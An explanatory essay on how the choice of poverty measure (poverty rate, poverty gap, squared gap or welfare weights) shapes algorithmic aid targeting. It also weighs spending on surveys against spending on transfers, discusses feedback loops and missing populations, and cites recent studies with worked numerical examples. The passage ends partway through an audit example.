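A poverty line, like a phase of the hunger scale, puts people in very different conditions into one category. Someone living on $2.00 a day and someone living on $0.50 both fall below $2.15, the World Bank's extreme poverty line until 2025. A system that only counts the people below the line treats them alike. A designer who thinks the person on $0.50 has a stronger claim to aid must write that into the objective, and the usual formulas differ greatly in how much more weight they give that person.

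### One family of poverty measures

The poverty rate, the poverty gap and the squared gap all come from one formula. Let z be the poverty line, y a person's consumption and N the number of people in the population. For each person below the line, take the shortfall z − y and raise it to the power α. Then add up the results and divide by N:

Poverty = (1/N) × sum of (z − y)^α

When α is 0, every poor person adds 1 to the sum, however poor they are, so the result is the poverty rate. When α is 1, the result is the poverty gap. When α is 2, someone twice as far below the poverty line counts four times as much, and the result is the squared poverty gap. Economists call these the FGT indices, after Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, who published them in 1984.

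Suppose a system has $0.15 to give and must choose between the person on $2.00 and the person on $0.50. Their shortfalls are $0.15 and $1.65. The table gives totals for the two people, but averages would lead to the same choice.

| Measure | Before | $0.15 to the person on $2.00 | $0.15 to the person on $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People below the line | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total shortfall | $1.80 | $1.65 | $1.65 |
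| Total squared shortfall | 2.745 | 2.7225 | 2.2725 |

If the system minimises the poverty rate, it must pay the person on $2.00, because that person then reaches the line. If it minimises the gap, the two choices are equally good. If it minimises the squared gap, it pays the person on $0.50, because that lowers the total 21 times as much as paying the person on $2.00.

Many objectives only count people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, for example, score a hypothetical programme in Ethiopia by how many people below the poverty line it correctly identifies. A formula that gave more credit for identifying the poorest would also change how useful a new survey is.

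### Diminishing returns and the worst-off

All three measures ignore anyone above the line. A utility function with diminishing returns has no line. It counts everyone, but values an extra dollar less the more a person already has. In the most common version:

Value of an extra dollar = 1 / y^η

The number η (eta) sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. If η is 0, a dollar is worth the same to everyone, and the system maximises total consumption. If η is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the consumption, and welfare is the logarithm of consumption. In Hanna and Olken's formula, a dollar is worth about eight times as much to someone with half the consumption, which corresponds to an η of 3.

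| η | Value of a dollar to the person on $0.50, relative to the person on $2.00 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 |

As η rises without limit, only the worst-off person counts, a rule economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. This is more extreme than most people would accept, though it sounds like the principle of impartiality. A system following it would spend $1,000 to raise the worst-off person's consumption by one cent rather than give a dollar each to 1,000 people who were almost as poor.

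High values of η also make a system very sensitive to errors in the data. When η is 3, a dollar for someone recorded as living on $0.05 a day counts 1,000 times as much as a dollar for someone on $0.50. The money would go first to the person recorded at $0.05, even if an interviewer had misplaced a decimal point. Under the squared gap, the value of a small payment is proportional to the shortfall, so that person would count only 1.3 times as much (a shortfall of $2.10 divided by one of $1.65). The squared gap is therefore safer with rough data, although it places no value on helping a family just above the line.

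### Training a system on a poverty measure

Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, put these measures directly into a targeting system. They used household surveys from 34 countries, where 76% of the world's extremely poor people live. The system sets a transfer of zero or more for each kind of household, based only on facts that officials could plausibly verify, such as wall materials, livestock and schooling.

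Write x for the facts about a household, Y for its consumption per person, t(x) for its transfer and B for the budget per person. L is the loss, meaning how much a person at a given level of consumption adds to the poverty measure. The system solves:

Minimise the average of L(Y + t(x)), with average t(x) no greater than B

A proxy means test uses a formula that minimises the squared error in predicting consumption before anyone receives money, and officials choose the payment size separately. Sahoo and colleagues see no obvious formal link between this procedure and minimising any poverty or welfare measure.

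A proxy means test ignores how much consumption varies among households that look alike. Suppose the formula predicts $2.50 a day for both teachers and market traders, and so gives them the same score. Nearly all the teachers live on $2.30 to $2.70, but the traders' earnings vary so much that a third of them are poor, living on less than $2.15.

### Why minimising the rate can favour the less poor

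With perfect information, the cheapest way to lower the poverty rate is to start with the people just below the poverty line. Real systems don't know anyone's exact consumption, but they can also favor people near the line over the poorest.

Suppose 100 people have thatched roofs and live on amounts spread evenly between $0.50 and $1.50 a day. Another 100 have tin roofs and live on $1.75 to $2.75, also spread evenly. The poverty line is $2.15, so everyone in the thatched group is poor, as are 40 people in the tin group. The system allocates $40 a day based only on roof type.

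| Use of the $40 | People lifted to the line | Fall in the total shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 to each person with a tin roof | 40 | $8 |
| $0.40 to each person with a thatched roof | 0 | $40 |

A system that minimises the poverty rate gives everything to the tin group, most of whom are not poor, while one that minimises the poverty gap gives everything to the thatched group.

The reason is what a small additional payment achieves. If everyone in a group gets one more cent, the only people who cross the line are those within a cent of it. The poverty rate therefore falls fastest where many people are just below the line. The total shortfall, by contrast, falls by one cent for every person who is still poor. For a group that already receives t per person:

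Fall in the poverty rate per extra dollar = f(z − t)

Fall in the poverty gap per extra dollar = F(z − t)

Here F(z − t) is the share of the group still poor after the transfer, those whose consumption without aid is below z − t. The density f(z − t) measures how concentrated the group is around that consumption level.

The general property behind this is *convexity*, which means that each extra dollar given to a person lowers the measure by no more than the dollar before did. The poverty rate doesn't meet this condition. For the person on $0.50, the first $1.64 leaves the rate unchanged, and the next cent lowers it. The poverty gap meets the condition, because each dollar lowers it equally up to the line and has no effect after that. The squared gap and the logarithm of consumption also meet it, since each dollar has less effect than the last.

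Suppose one kind of household is poorer than another at every percentile, meaning that its poorest tenth is poorer than the other's poorest tenth, and so on up. Sahoo and colleagues call a policy *weakly equitable* if the poorer kind always gets at least as much of any addition to the budget. They prove that for any measure that isn't convex, there is some population in which the best policy is not weakly equitable. They also prove that for the gap, the squared gap and a wide range of other convex measures, the best policy is always weakly equitable, provided that the facts about a household leave real doubt about its consumption. With perfect information, the tie between the people on $2.00 and $0.50 would return.

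### Minimising the gap and the worst-off group

Another attraction of minimising the gap is that the system should always give the next dollar to the group with the highest remaining poverty rate. This is because an extra dollar to a group lowers the gap by the share of that group who are still poor. The system pays the group with the highest rate until its rate falls to that of the next group, and then pays both. When the money runs out, every group that receives anything has the same poverty rate, λ (lambda), and no other group has a higher one.

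No other use of the same budget can make the highest rate lower than λ. To get below it, the system would have to pay more to every group that is receiving money, and it has nothing left to pay them with. The policy that minimises the gap therefore also minimises the poverty rate of the worst-off group. The transfer for each kind of household is:

t(x) = z − q(x), or zero if that is negative

Here q(x) is the level of consumption that a share λ of such households fall below. If λ is 10%, each group gets enough to bring all but its poorest tenth up to the line.

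In the roof example, with a budget of $125 a day, the system gives everyone in the thatched group $1.25. Their poverty rate falls from 100% to 40%, the same as the tin group's, which leaves 80 people poor in total. Giving $40 to the tin group and $85 to the thatched group would also leave 80 people poor, but all of them would be in the thatched group, and their total shortfall would be $32 instead of $16. With $185 a day, the system would pay $1.55 to each person in the thatched group and $0.30 to each person in the tin group, leaving 10% of each group below the line.

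This guarantee concerns how many people in a group are poor, not how poor they are. Suppose 90% of people in one district are below the poverty line, but only slightly, so its poverty gap is $0.20 per person. In another district, 80% are below the line and the gap is $1.00 per person. A system that minimises the gap gives its first dollar to the first district, although poverty is far deeper in the second. The theorem about weakly equitable policies does not prevent this, because neither district is poorer at every percentile.

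The squared gap handles this case better. By the same reasoning, an extra dollar lowers it in proportion to the group's remaining average shortfall, so the first dollar goes to the district with the $1.00 gap. For an agency that works mostly where nearly everyone is poor, the ordinary gap distinguishes too little between bad and desperate conditions.

Raising the poverty line makes the problem worse. The World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* (2026) defends a low line, now $3 a day, partly as a way to focus scarce resources. If the line in the roof example were $3.00, everyone in both groups would be below it. The first dollars would reduce the gap equally in either group, so the objective would not favour starting with the thatched-roof group. The choice of line therefore affects how the objective weighs degrees of poverty, and a designer who minimises the gap should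 set the line low enough that many people in the area are above it.

### What it would cost in 34 countries

To apply the gap formula, Sahoo and colleagues had to predict low percentiles of consumption instead of averages, so they trained neural networks with a penalty that treats overestimates and underestimates differently. For the 10th percentile, overestimating consumption by a dollar is penalized nine times as heavily as underestimating it by a dollar, which pushes the prediction down to a level that a tenth of similar households fall below. The researchers trained the networks on 60% of the households in each survey and used the other 40% to calculate how many people would still be poor after the transfers.

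Across the 34 countries, 13% of people live on less than $2.15 a day in 2017 prices, adjusted for differences in the cost of living. Reducing this rate to 1% in every country would cost $211 billion a year. The table compares this with the cost of other approaches. All of them have the same target except paying everyone $2.15 a day, which would end extreme poverty completely. The last four amounts are calculated from the percentages Sahoo and colleagues report.

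| Policy | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Perfect information about everyone's consumption | $52 billion |
| Transfers of any size, based on household facts | $211 billion |
| One fixed transfer size per country, based on household facts | $293 billion (39% more) |
| Transfers based only on region and urban or rural location | $306 billion (45% more) |
| The same transfer to everyone in a country | $370 billion |
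| $2.15 a day to everyone | $1,110 billion |

The policy based on household facts costs 4.0 times the reduction in the poverty gap that it achieves, and 19% of what a universal income of $2.15 would cost. Most of the spending above the $52 billion is due to uncertainty about how poor each household is. To bring nearly all of a group up to the line, the system has to pay everyone in it almost as much as its poorest members need. Even in the simple roof example, $185 closes only $122 of the shortfall. Among the 34 countries, the cost ranges from 1.3 to 14.7 times the total poverty gap. In some of the poorest countries, where most people are below the line, choosing recipients saves little compared with paying everyone the same amount.

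The size of the payment mattered more than the method of choosing recipients. With a fixed payment, an ordinary proxy means test did about as well as a system trained on the gap, as long as the payment size was set from the data. When the researchers set payments at 20% of poor people's average consumption, which is typical of real programmes, no budget could reduce poverty very far, because the payments lifted few people over the poverty line. An agency that can afford only small payments still does some good, because a dollar given to someone far below the line reduces the gap by a dollar.

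Sahoo and colleagues also trained policies to minimise the poverty rate directly, but these cost slightly more than the gap policies for the same reduction in the rate. To minimise the rate, a model must estimate how many people are exactly at the poverty line, which takes much more data than estimating how many are below it. So an agency that reports the poverty rate to its donors can still use the gap as its objective without spending more to reduce the rate.

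The choice between the gap and a logarithmic utility function seemed to matter little. With the budget needed to reach 1% poverty, the gap policies produced only 1% less welfare than policies trained to maximise the average logarithm of consumption. The size of this difference is hard to judge because the paper describes it both as 1% of the level of welfare and as 1% of the increase. The level of a logarithm depends on the units of consumption, so 1% of the level could be a much larger share of the increase the transfers produced. The two objectives might also differ more if η were 3, or if the budget were as small as most humanitarian budgets.

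For Togo, the researchers replaced the household facts with satellite data. This raised the cost of transfers by 18%, from $1.51 billion to about $1.78 billion a year, which was still 24% less than paying everyone the same amount. Satellite data would save the $16 million needed to interview every household but add $272 million in transfers. Using both kinds of data lowered the cost by 6% compared with household facts alone. These results assume there is a recent national survey to train on.

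All the estimates assume that a dollar of aid raises consumption by a dollar, which is reasonable in a peaceful country but not in a besieged town. The totals also far exceed humanitarian budgets, but a smaller budget allows more accurate targeting. In Togo, policies that reduced poverty only slightly spent at least 80% of their money on closing the gap, because they could pay only the households most likely to be poor.

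### People the surveys miss

The 34 countries do not include Afghanistan, Somalia or South Sudan. All three have surveys, but Sahoo and colleagues could not get reliable currency conversions for the right years. These three countries contain roughly 5% of the world's extremely poor people, and another 13% live in countries whose survey data are not available to researchers. Sahoo and colleagues estimated a worldwide cost of $304 billion a year by assuming that costs in the missing countries follow the pattern in the others.

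Some of the included countries have little usable data either. The survey from Sudan dates from 2009, before South Sudan became independent and long before the present war. Based on that survey, the estimated extreme poverty rate is 19%, and reducing it to 1% would cost $3.4 billion a year. Yemen's survey is from 2014. The Ethiopian data leave out Tigray, and the Nigerian data leave out Borno state. Sahoo and colleagues say their figures describe conditions at the time of each survey, so they should not be read as estimates for Sudan or Yemen now.

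The surveys also under-represent refugees and other displaced people. Giving every one of them $2.15 a day would raise the worldwide cost from 0.28% to 0.32% of global GDP, or by about a seventh. Leaving them out changes the total only slightly, but it greatly weakens the claim that the policy protects the worst-off group.

That claim covers only groups in the data. Suppose the roof example has another 20 people, who live in tents and are all poor. No interviewer has visited them, so the system has no entry for tents. It spends $185 a day and reports that no group has a poverty rate above 10%. The rate in the tents is still 100%, and the true overall rate is 18%.

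The guarantee also weakens when the survey reaches a group but misses some of its members. Suppose interviewers in the thatched group missed the 20 people living on less than $0.70. The survey then shows consumption from $0.70 to $1.50, with a 10th percentile of $0.78, so the system pays each person $1.37. That leaves 28% of the group below the line, but the test data would show 10% because they come from the same survey. Missing the poorest 20 people raises the group's average consumption by only $0.10, but it raises the 10th percentile by $0.18. A system built to protect the poorest therefore depends heavily on data about the people surveys are most likely to miss.

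The recorded facts also limit how finely the groups can be divided. Sahoo and colleagues left out ethnicity, religion and caste for ethical and political reasons. If members of a minority are poorer than neighbours with the same kind of house and schooling, their poverty rate can remain well above λ, and the calculation will not reveal it.

A designer can partly fix this by adding the missing group by hand. If analysts assume that people in tents have the same range of incomes as people with thatched roofs, the system will pay them $1.55 each, adding $31 a day in total. When a group's range is very uncertain, the gap formula will usually give it more, at least if the budget is large enough to make λ small. The formula then works much like assuming the worst plausible case by default, which put the unsurveyed district A ahead of B. Someone still has to supply the range, and it can't be checked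 mathematically.

### Who should set the weights

Impartiality gives priority to the most urgent cases, which is hard to reconcile with minimising the poverty rate but consistent with using the squared gap or any utility function with a fairly high η. Choosing among these remaining formulas means deciding how many people near the poverty line should outweigh one destitute person. Engineers have no special authority to decide this, so some researchers have asked the public.

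*What is the public's social welfare function?* (Layard and Oparina, 2026) surveyed 2,068 adults in the United Kingdom about life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10. The survey set the value of helping someone rise from 2 to 3 at 100 and asked what each higher step was worth. The median answer for a rise from 8 to 9 was 50. With these weights, moving 1,000 people from 2 to 3 (a score of 100,000) is better than moving 1,500 people from 8 to 9 (75,000).

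The survey answers fit the same formula as before, with life satisfaction in place of consumption and an η of 0.48. An aid agency could not use 0.48 for money, because an extra dollar usually adds less to a richer person's satisfaction. The value of a dollar should therefore fall faster as people get richer than it would with an η of 0.48.

A bigger difficulty is that the answers depend on how the question is asked. Layard and Oparina compare their results with a study by Cooper and colleagues, who asked 300 British adults to choose between gambles over life satisfaction. If moving someone from 2 to 4 is worth 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 is worth more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's survey, but about 2 to 12 in the study with gambles. Research on income has the same problem. Questions about taking money from one person to give to another usually produce an η between 0.1 and 0.5, while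 questions that compare whole societies produce values from 1 to over 3. For the people on $0.50 and $2.00, an η of 0.5 makes a dollar worth twice as much to the poorer person, while an η of 3 makes it worth 64 times as much.

Some respondents' answers may not reflect a view at all. In the British survey, 21% said the questions made no sense to them, and their answers implied almost no concern for inequality (an η of −0.10). Among people who said the questions made complete sense, η was 0.61. It also varied with how people rated their own lives, from 0.14 among those who answered 10 out of 10 to about 0.5 among those who answered 7 or below. A survey of donor countries might therefore give less weight to the worst-off than a survey of people who need aid.

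The public may also want weights that humanitarian principles forbid. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, asked 315 Mexican residents which households should get cash transfers. Respondents most wanted a programme to consider income, household size, and the age, education and indigenous status of the household head. A government might have good reasons to favour indigenous families after generations of exclusion, but an aid agency bound by non-discrimination would have to show that they were in greater need.

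Before settling the weights, an agency can check whether they change the allocation. In the roof example, the first dollar goes to the thatched group under the ordinary gap, the squared gap and every η above 0, so people who disagree about η can still agree on the allocation. In the example of the two districts, who gets help first depends on the formula. Cases like the second are worth putting to donors, local authorities and the people affected, and are much easier to discuss than a value of η.

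*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes to learn the weights from people in many cultures. A companion survey called Allot presents participants with 27 dilemmas about scarce aid, in six languages. The model keeps eight sets of weights and mixes them according to a participant's background, since averaging everyone's answers could produce a rule that nobody holds. The model would rank cases for a person to review and could not reject anyone by itself. Staff would set the weights and could overrule the ranking. But if the money runs out before the end of the list, the people remaining get nothing, even though no one has rejected them.

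So far Nowak has trained the model only on synthetic answers. A program generated 104 million responses from preferences Nowak had written down, and the model passed all 16 planned checks, most of which tested whether it could recover those preferences. Testing on synthetic answers is a sensible way to find software faults, but it provides no evidence about what people think is fair. When the paper came out in November 2026, only 12 people had used the survey and six had finished it, all as part of internal testing. Nowak is keeping the model's seven criteria secret until August 2030 to avoid influencing future participants, so an aid agency cannot yet see which criteria it would be using.

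## How much to spend on measurement and how much on aid

An agency can weigh degrees of poverty only among households it knows something about, and gathering that information takes money from the same budget as the aid. At a typical price of $13 an interview, $1,300 pays for interviews with 100 households or $100 grants to 13 households. The agency could also use the money to increase existing grants. The best choice depends on how many people the agency can serve, what it already knows and what counts toward its objective.

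### More places or better predictions

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare serving more people with predicting more accurately. Their programme tries to reach the worst-off group in a population, such as the poorest fifth, and ranks people with an imperfect model. Its value, V, is the share of that group it serves, or one minus the exclusion error. The *prediction-access ratio* is:

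(Rise in V from adding Δ to capacity) / (rise in V from adding Δ to R²)

If the ratio is above 1, raising capacity by ten percentage points achieves more than raising R² by ten points. To calculate V, the researchers assume that welfare and the model's errors are normally distributed. The table applies their formula to a programme for the poorest fifth, with a capacity of 20% and an R² of 0.25.

| Change | Share of the poorest fifth served |
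|---|---|
| None | 43.6% |
| Raise R² from 0.25 to 0.45 | 54.4% |
| Raise capacity from 20% to 40% | 69.0% |

The extra capacity adds 25.4 points and the better model adds 10.8, so the ratio is about 2.4.

Capacity matters even more when the programme is tiny. Suppose the same model selects 1,000 people from a population of 100,000. About 710 of them will come from the poorest fifth, because the model only has to pick the most obvious cases. A perfect model would raise this to 1,000, while keeping the current model and adding another 1,000 places would raise it to about 1,320.

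Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo prove that, for small changes, the ratio of the gain from expanding capacity to the gain from improving prediction is at least 1 if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and capacity is no larger than the target group. They call prediction a "first and last-mile effort" because it matters most when the model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and there are just enough places for the target group. Records on 274,515 German jobseekers gave broadly similar results. The model there had an R² of only 0.15, and replacing it with a decision tree simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper lost 1 to 8% of the model's value.

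The ratio compares equal changes in capacity and R², but their costs can be very different. In a country with 27.3 million households, adding 20 points of capacity at $100 per household costs $546 million a year. With a ratio of 2.4, raising R² by 20 points would be the better choice if it cost less than about $230 million. A ratio above 1 therefore does not by itself show that an agency should spend its money on capacity.

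The formula also assumes that the model has some information about everyone. Prediction matters most where R² is effectively zero, as it is in a district with no data. The result is a good argument against endlessly refining a model that already works, but not against a first survey of an unmeasured district.

### When individual predictions are worth having

Some programmes may not need predictions about individuals. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares two ways to spend a budget. An agency can pay for a prediction about every person and help those with the lowest predicted welfare, or it can rank whole units, such as districts, by average welfare and help everyone in the worst-off ones.

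Let r be the share of people who are too well off to benefit fully from the aid. Let g measure how much this share differs between units, from 0 if they are all the same to 1 if they range evenly from zero to 2r. Let b be the budget as a share of the cost of serving everyone. Helping whole units is at least as good whenever predictions would use up this share of the budget or more:

r × (1 − g(1 − b))

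If r is 30% and b is 10%, the threshold is 30% of the budget when all units are alike, 16.5% when g is 0.5, and 3% when g is 1. These thresholds hold even if the predictions are perfect. When districts are very unequal, most of the benefit comes from choosing the right districts.

Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with household incomes in eight school districts around Los Angeles. They assumed that predictions cost 20% of the budget and that local staff could screen out the best-off 30%. Choosing whole districts did better than individual prediction around Los Angeles but worse in Utah, where districts differed about half as much.

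Shirali and colleagues' main model assumes that district averages cost nothing. In practice, interviewing a random 300 households in a district of 10,000 would cost $3,900 at $13 each and give a poverty rate accurate to within about 6 percentage points. Registering every household would cost $130,000. The sample still requires access to the district. The model also gives equal weight to helping a destitute person and helping a moderately poor one. The results are similar when the worst-off gain slightly more, but a strong preference for the poorest should justify spending more on individual predictions.

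### The Ethiopian simulation

*Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026; another version is titled *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*) compares spending on surveys, more recipients and larger transfers in a single simulation. The researchers used data on 4,694 households from a 2015 national survey of Ethiopia. They fitted a proxy means test with 54 variables to three-quarters of the households, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times.

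Each survey costs $13 and each recipient gets $100 a year, both adjusted for local prices. The $100 is about 8% of an average household's annual consumption. The programme starts by surveying 20% of households (its coverage) and giving aid to 5% (its capacity). Nationally, that would mean about 5.5 million surveyed households and 1.4 million recipients.

The researchers tried two objectives. The first counts the recipients whose consumption is below the national average. The *Meta-Design* version reports that the starting mix is already efficient by that measure. The second is Hanna and Olken's welfare formula, which gives poorer recipients more weight. Under that formula, extra money should go to data collection first.

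The size of the registry probably explains this. It holds four households for every place, so the programme can fill its places with the poorest quarter of them. Nearly all of these households count as poor, so more surveys can hardly raise the share of recipients who are poor. But the welfare formula also depends on how poor the recipients are. With everyone in the registry, the programme could choose the poorest 5% of the whole country instead of the poorest 25% of the fifth that is now registered.

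Under the welfare formula, surveys are also more valuable when coverage starts at 1%, when the programme serves many people, and when transfers are large. For a new programme with no data, a mix of surveys and transfers is best under either objective if the budget is below about $1.5 billion. With a larger budget, it is best to survey everyone.

"Data first" does not mean surveying the whole country before paying anyone, which would cost $355 million when the starting programme pays out only $137 million a year. The survey cost per recipient is $13 divided by the share of surveyed households that the programme serves. This comes to $52 if it serves one in four households and $260, well over the value of the grant, if it serves one in 20. Reusing the registry for 3.7 years, the average time between mass updates, would reduce the $260 to about $70 a year.

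The two versions treat unsurveyed households differently. In *Empirically Understanding the Value of Prediction in Allocation*, they can receive aid only if places remain after every surveyed household has one. The *Meta-Design* version assigns them the average consumption and picks among them at random. Its appendix also charts results with unsurveyed households placed last, but states no finding.

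At 5% capacity, both rules should choose the same people, because enough surveyed households have below-average predictions to fill every place. The rules start to differ when capacity exceeds roughly half of coverage (10% here).

In a large programme, the way the system ranks unsurveyed households can make a great difference. Suppose surveys cover 40% of households and the programme can give grants to 60%. If unsurveyed households go to the end of the queue, every surveyed household gets a grant, including the richest, so the surveys don't help direct grants to poorer households. If the system instead assumes that unsurveyed households have average wealth, they go ahead of surveyed households that are richer than average. Some of the case for surveying everyone in a large programme may therefore come from the default rule for ranking unsurveyed households.

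### If the poorest are likelier to be missing

Neither version specifies how the simulation picks the households that lose their data. It probably picks them at random, but real registries may miss poorer families more often.

Suppose a district has 1,000 households, a registry of 200 and a programme with 50 places. If the registry is a random sample, it holds about 10 of the poorest 50 households. If the poorest households are half as likely to register as others, it holds about 5. Even if the programme ranked the registered households perfectly, it would then reach only about 5 of the poorest 50, so the simulation would understate the benefit of complete coverage.

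But a registration drive could achieve less than expected. With random sampling, 100 more interviews would find about 5 of the poorest 50. If the drive misses the same kinds of families as before, it will find about 3. Hard-to-reach families may also cost far more than $13 each. An agency that expects poor families to be missing should therefore pay for a different kind of survey, such as home visits in remote villages, before repeating the same kind.

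### A value-of-information example

An agency can estimate what a survey is worth before paying for it. Suppose it has $300,000 for $100 grants and will give all of them to random households in one district. A survey of district B found that 60% of households are poor. Nobody has surveyed district A, but analysts think its poverty rate is equally likely to be 20% or 80%.

Without a survey, the agency should choose B, where its 3,000 grants will reach 1,800 poor households. In A they would reach 1,500 on average. If the agency spends $20,000 on a survey of A, it can afford 2,800 grants. Half the time, the survey will show a rate of 80%, and the grants will reach 2,240 poor households in A. Otherwise the agency will choose B, where they will reach 1,680. The average is 1,960, compared with 1,800 without the survey, so the survey is worth buying.

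The *value of information* is the expected result with the survey minus the best expected result without it. It depends on whether the survey's findings could change the decision, as the table shows for three sets of beliefs about A.

| Possible poverty rates in A, equally likely | Could a survey change the choice of B? | Most the survey is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% or 80% | Yes | $42,900 |
| 50% or 66% | Yes | $14,300 |
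| 10% or 50% | No | $0 |

The analysts are much less certain in the last row than in the second, but a survey in the last row would be worth nothing because the agency would choose B whatever the survey found. Accuracy also affects a survey's value. If a survey could distinguish 20% from 80% only four times out of five, its value would fall from $42,900 to $18,750.

The weakness of this method is that someone has to supply the probabilities. If analysts wrongly rule out a poverty rate above 60% in A, an agency that follows the method will not measure A, and nobody will discover the mistake.

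Surveys also take time. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) finds that allocating aid now can be better than waiting for more accurate information when inequality is high or the budget is large. An agency facing a famine could send food to B immediately and survey A at the same time.

### Where the next survey should go

In the example, the agency surveys A to decide whether to help A. Survey data also help train models that make predictions about other places, and the best places to survey for that purpose may be different.

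*Mapping on a Budget* (Betti, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) looks for the survey sites that would make a satellite map most accurate on average, given that new regions cost more to survey than familiar ones. One test started with 2,000 sites in ten Indian states and added more with a fixed budget. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting consumption maps.

| Method for choosing extra sites | R² |
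|---|---|
| No extra sites | 0.13 |
| Cheapest sites first | 0.16 |
| More sites in the same states | 0.18 |
| Random sites anywhere | 0.29 |
| Sites balanced across states | 0.33 |

Spreading the sites out worked much better than sampling as many as possible. The pattern was similar for soil data from Togo, although many of the differences in the study were within the margin of error. The advantage also shrank as remote sites became more expensive.

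Higher average accuracy doesn't always lead to better allocation, though. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the example of a driver choosing between a road with a fixed travel cost and one whose cost depends on conditions. A model with a higher R² leads to worse choices because it is wrong about when the driver should switch roads. More data from conditions where one road is clearly better would improve R² but not the choice, so the useful data come from near the switching point.

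An aid programme's switching point is the cut-off between the last district it can serve and the first it cannot. If it can serve 20 of 100 districts, another survey of the poorest one will rarely change which districts receive aid, but surveys of those ranked 15th to 25th might. A district with no data is also a candidate for a survey if its plausible range of ranks crosses the cut-off, even if its estimated rank is 60th.

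The evidence for focusing surveys on doubtful cases is mixed. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues simulated interviews with German jobseekers over 35 whose work history was missing. Interviewing all of them would have to reduce the typical prediction error by at least 20% to be as useful as using the same staff time to serve more people. If only those near the cut-off were interviewed, a reduction of less than 5% would be enough.

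However, Soman, Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?*, found no such advantage. They used 4,595 Togolese households with phone records and added training data in stages. Prioritizing households near the poverty line, those with the most uncertain predictions, or those in regions where the model performed worst did no better than choosing households at random.

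These results are compatible because the surveys had different purposes. The German interviews would improve predictions for the people interviewed, whose places were in doubt. The Togolese surveys trained a formula for everyone, which requires examples of all kinds of households. Soman and colleagues also focused on a poverty line that more than half the population fell below, far from the cut-off of a programme for the poorest few. They assumed that all surveys cost the same, which is reasonable for phone interviews but not for visits to remote villages.

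A sensible plan is to spread the training surveys widely, then spend the remaining measurement budget on places where a result could change who gets aid. *Data Informativeness in Linear Optimization under Uncertainty* (2026) studies the harder problem of choosing all the sites in advance, which is how most household surveys work.

### How aid and data reinforce each other

Aid workers collect data where they work. They register families, weigh children and report shortages, while a district without a programme may produce no new figures.

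Suppose 20% of people in district A are hungry and 30% in district B, and an agency can serve only one. It chooses B and gets fresh data from there every year. Drought then raises hunger in A to 60%, but the latest figure for A is still 20%, so the agency stays in B. Even perfectly accurate data on B would not correct this mistake.

The best evidence that such loops can persist comes from policing. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled software that uses the crimes officers discover to decide where to send officers next. They proved that it can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Adding crimes reported by the public to the data weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. *Beyond Ads* (2021) describes a similar risk that environmental inspectors will keep visiting one facility while another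 pollutes more often.

Aid differs from policing in that, if food aid works, measured hunger in B should fall, perhaps to 15%, and the agency will then turn to A. This weakens the loop, but it can also lead the agency to withdraw food from people who are eating only because of the aid.

A more reliable solution is to reserve some surveys for places the system would not choose. Suppose 20 districts get neither aid nor surveys, and the agency surveys two of them each year by lottery. Each district has a 59% chance of going five years without a survey. Surveying the districts in turn guarantees that each is reached within ten years, or within four if the agency surveys five a year. The right number depends on how fast conditions change, and two a year would be far too few in a war.

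A lottery lets the agency estimate how much need it is missing overall. If two randomly chosen districts contain 4,000 hungry people between them, the estimate for all 20 is 40,000. With only two districts the margin of error is huge, but the estimate is still better than assuming zero.

The agency could also give a small share of aid by lottery. This would bring staff into new places and, if they also surveyed people who did not win, let the agency estimate how much the aid helps. Suppose a targeted grant has a 60% chance of reaching a poor household and a random one has a 30% chance. Giving 50 of 1,000 grants at random would then reach 15 fewer poor households on average. The loss is modest but hard to reconcile with impartiality if the agency knows which families are needier. A lottery is easier to defend among districts or households that the data can't rank by need, since the agency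 has to choose between them somehow. Exploratory surveys are less of a problem because they can cover neglected places without diverting aid from a family already known to be destitute, although they use money that could have paid for grants.

### The burden on people who get nothing

In the Ethiopian starting programme, three out of four surveyed households receive no money. If the programme surveyed everyone and kept its 5% capacity, 19 out of 20 would receive none. The $13 price covers data collection, but not the family's time, loss of privacy or disappointment. The *Meta-Design* version acknowledges that the analysis leaves out things that are hard to quantify.

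Even a small burden on the families interviewed adds up when few are eligible. If each interview costs a family $1 in lost work and it takes 20 interviews to find one recipient, families lose $20 for every $100 grant, and those who get nothing bear $19 of that. In a war, a list of names and locations can also endanger people if an armed group obtains it.

This objection applies much more to registering everyone than to sampling. The 300 interviews described earlier would usually be enough to tell whether a district of 10,000 households is among the poorest. The agency could then limit household registration to districts where it has money to spend, pay people for their time, and tell them before the interview how likely they are to receive anything.

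## Checking a running system against its stated goal

An agency can interview a few hundred people to learn whether a district is poor before aid arrives, and interview a similar sample after the system has chosen recipients to learn how many of the neediest people it missed. If the agency checks only people in its own records, it tests the system where the system is most likely to work.

### An audit that includes unmeasured places

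Suppose a region has 100,000 households, of which 30,000 are poor, and a programme there can enrol 30,000 households. The registry covers almost everyone in some areas and only part of the population in others, and the agency has no data on a few areas.

| Area | Households | Poor households | Poor households selected | Exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good coverage | 80,000 | 20,000 | 17,000 | 15% |
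| Partial coverage | 15,000 | 6,000 | 4,200 | 30% |
| No data | 5,000 | 4,000 | 200 | 95% |
| Total | 100,000 | 30,000 | 21,400 | 29% |

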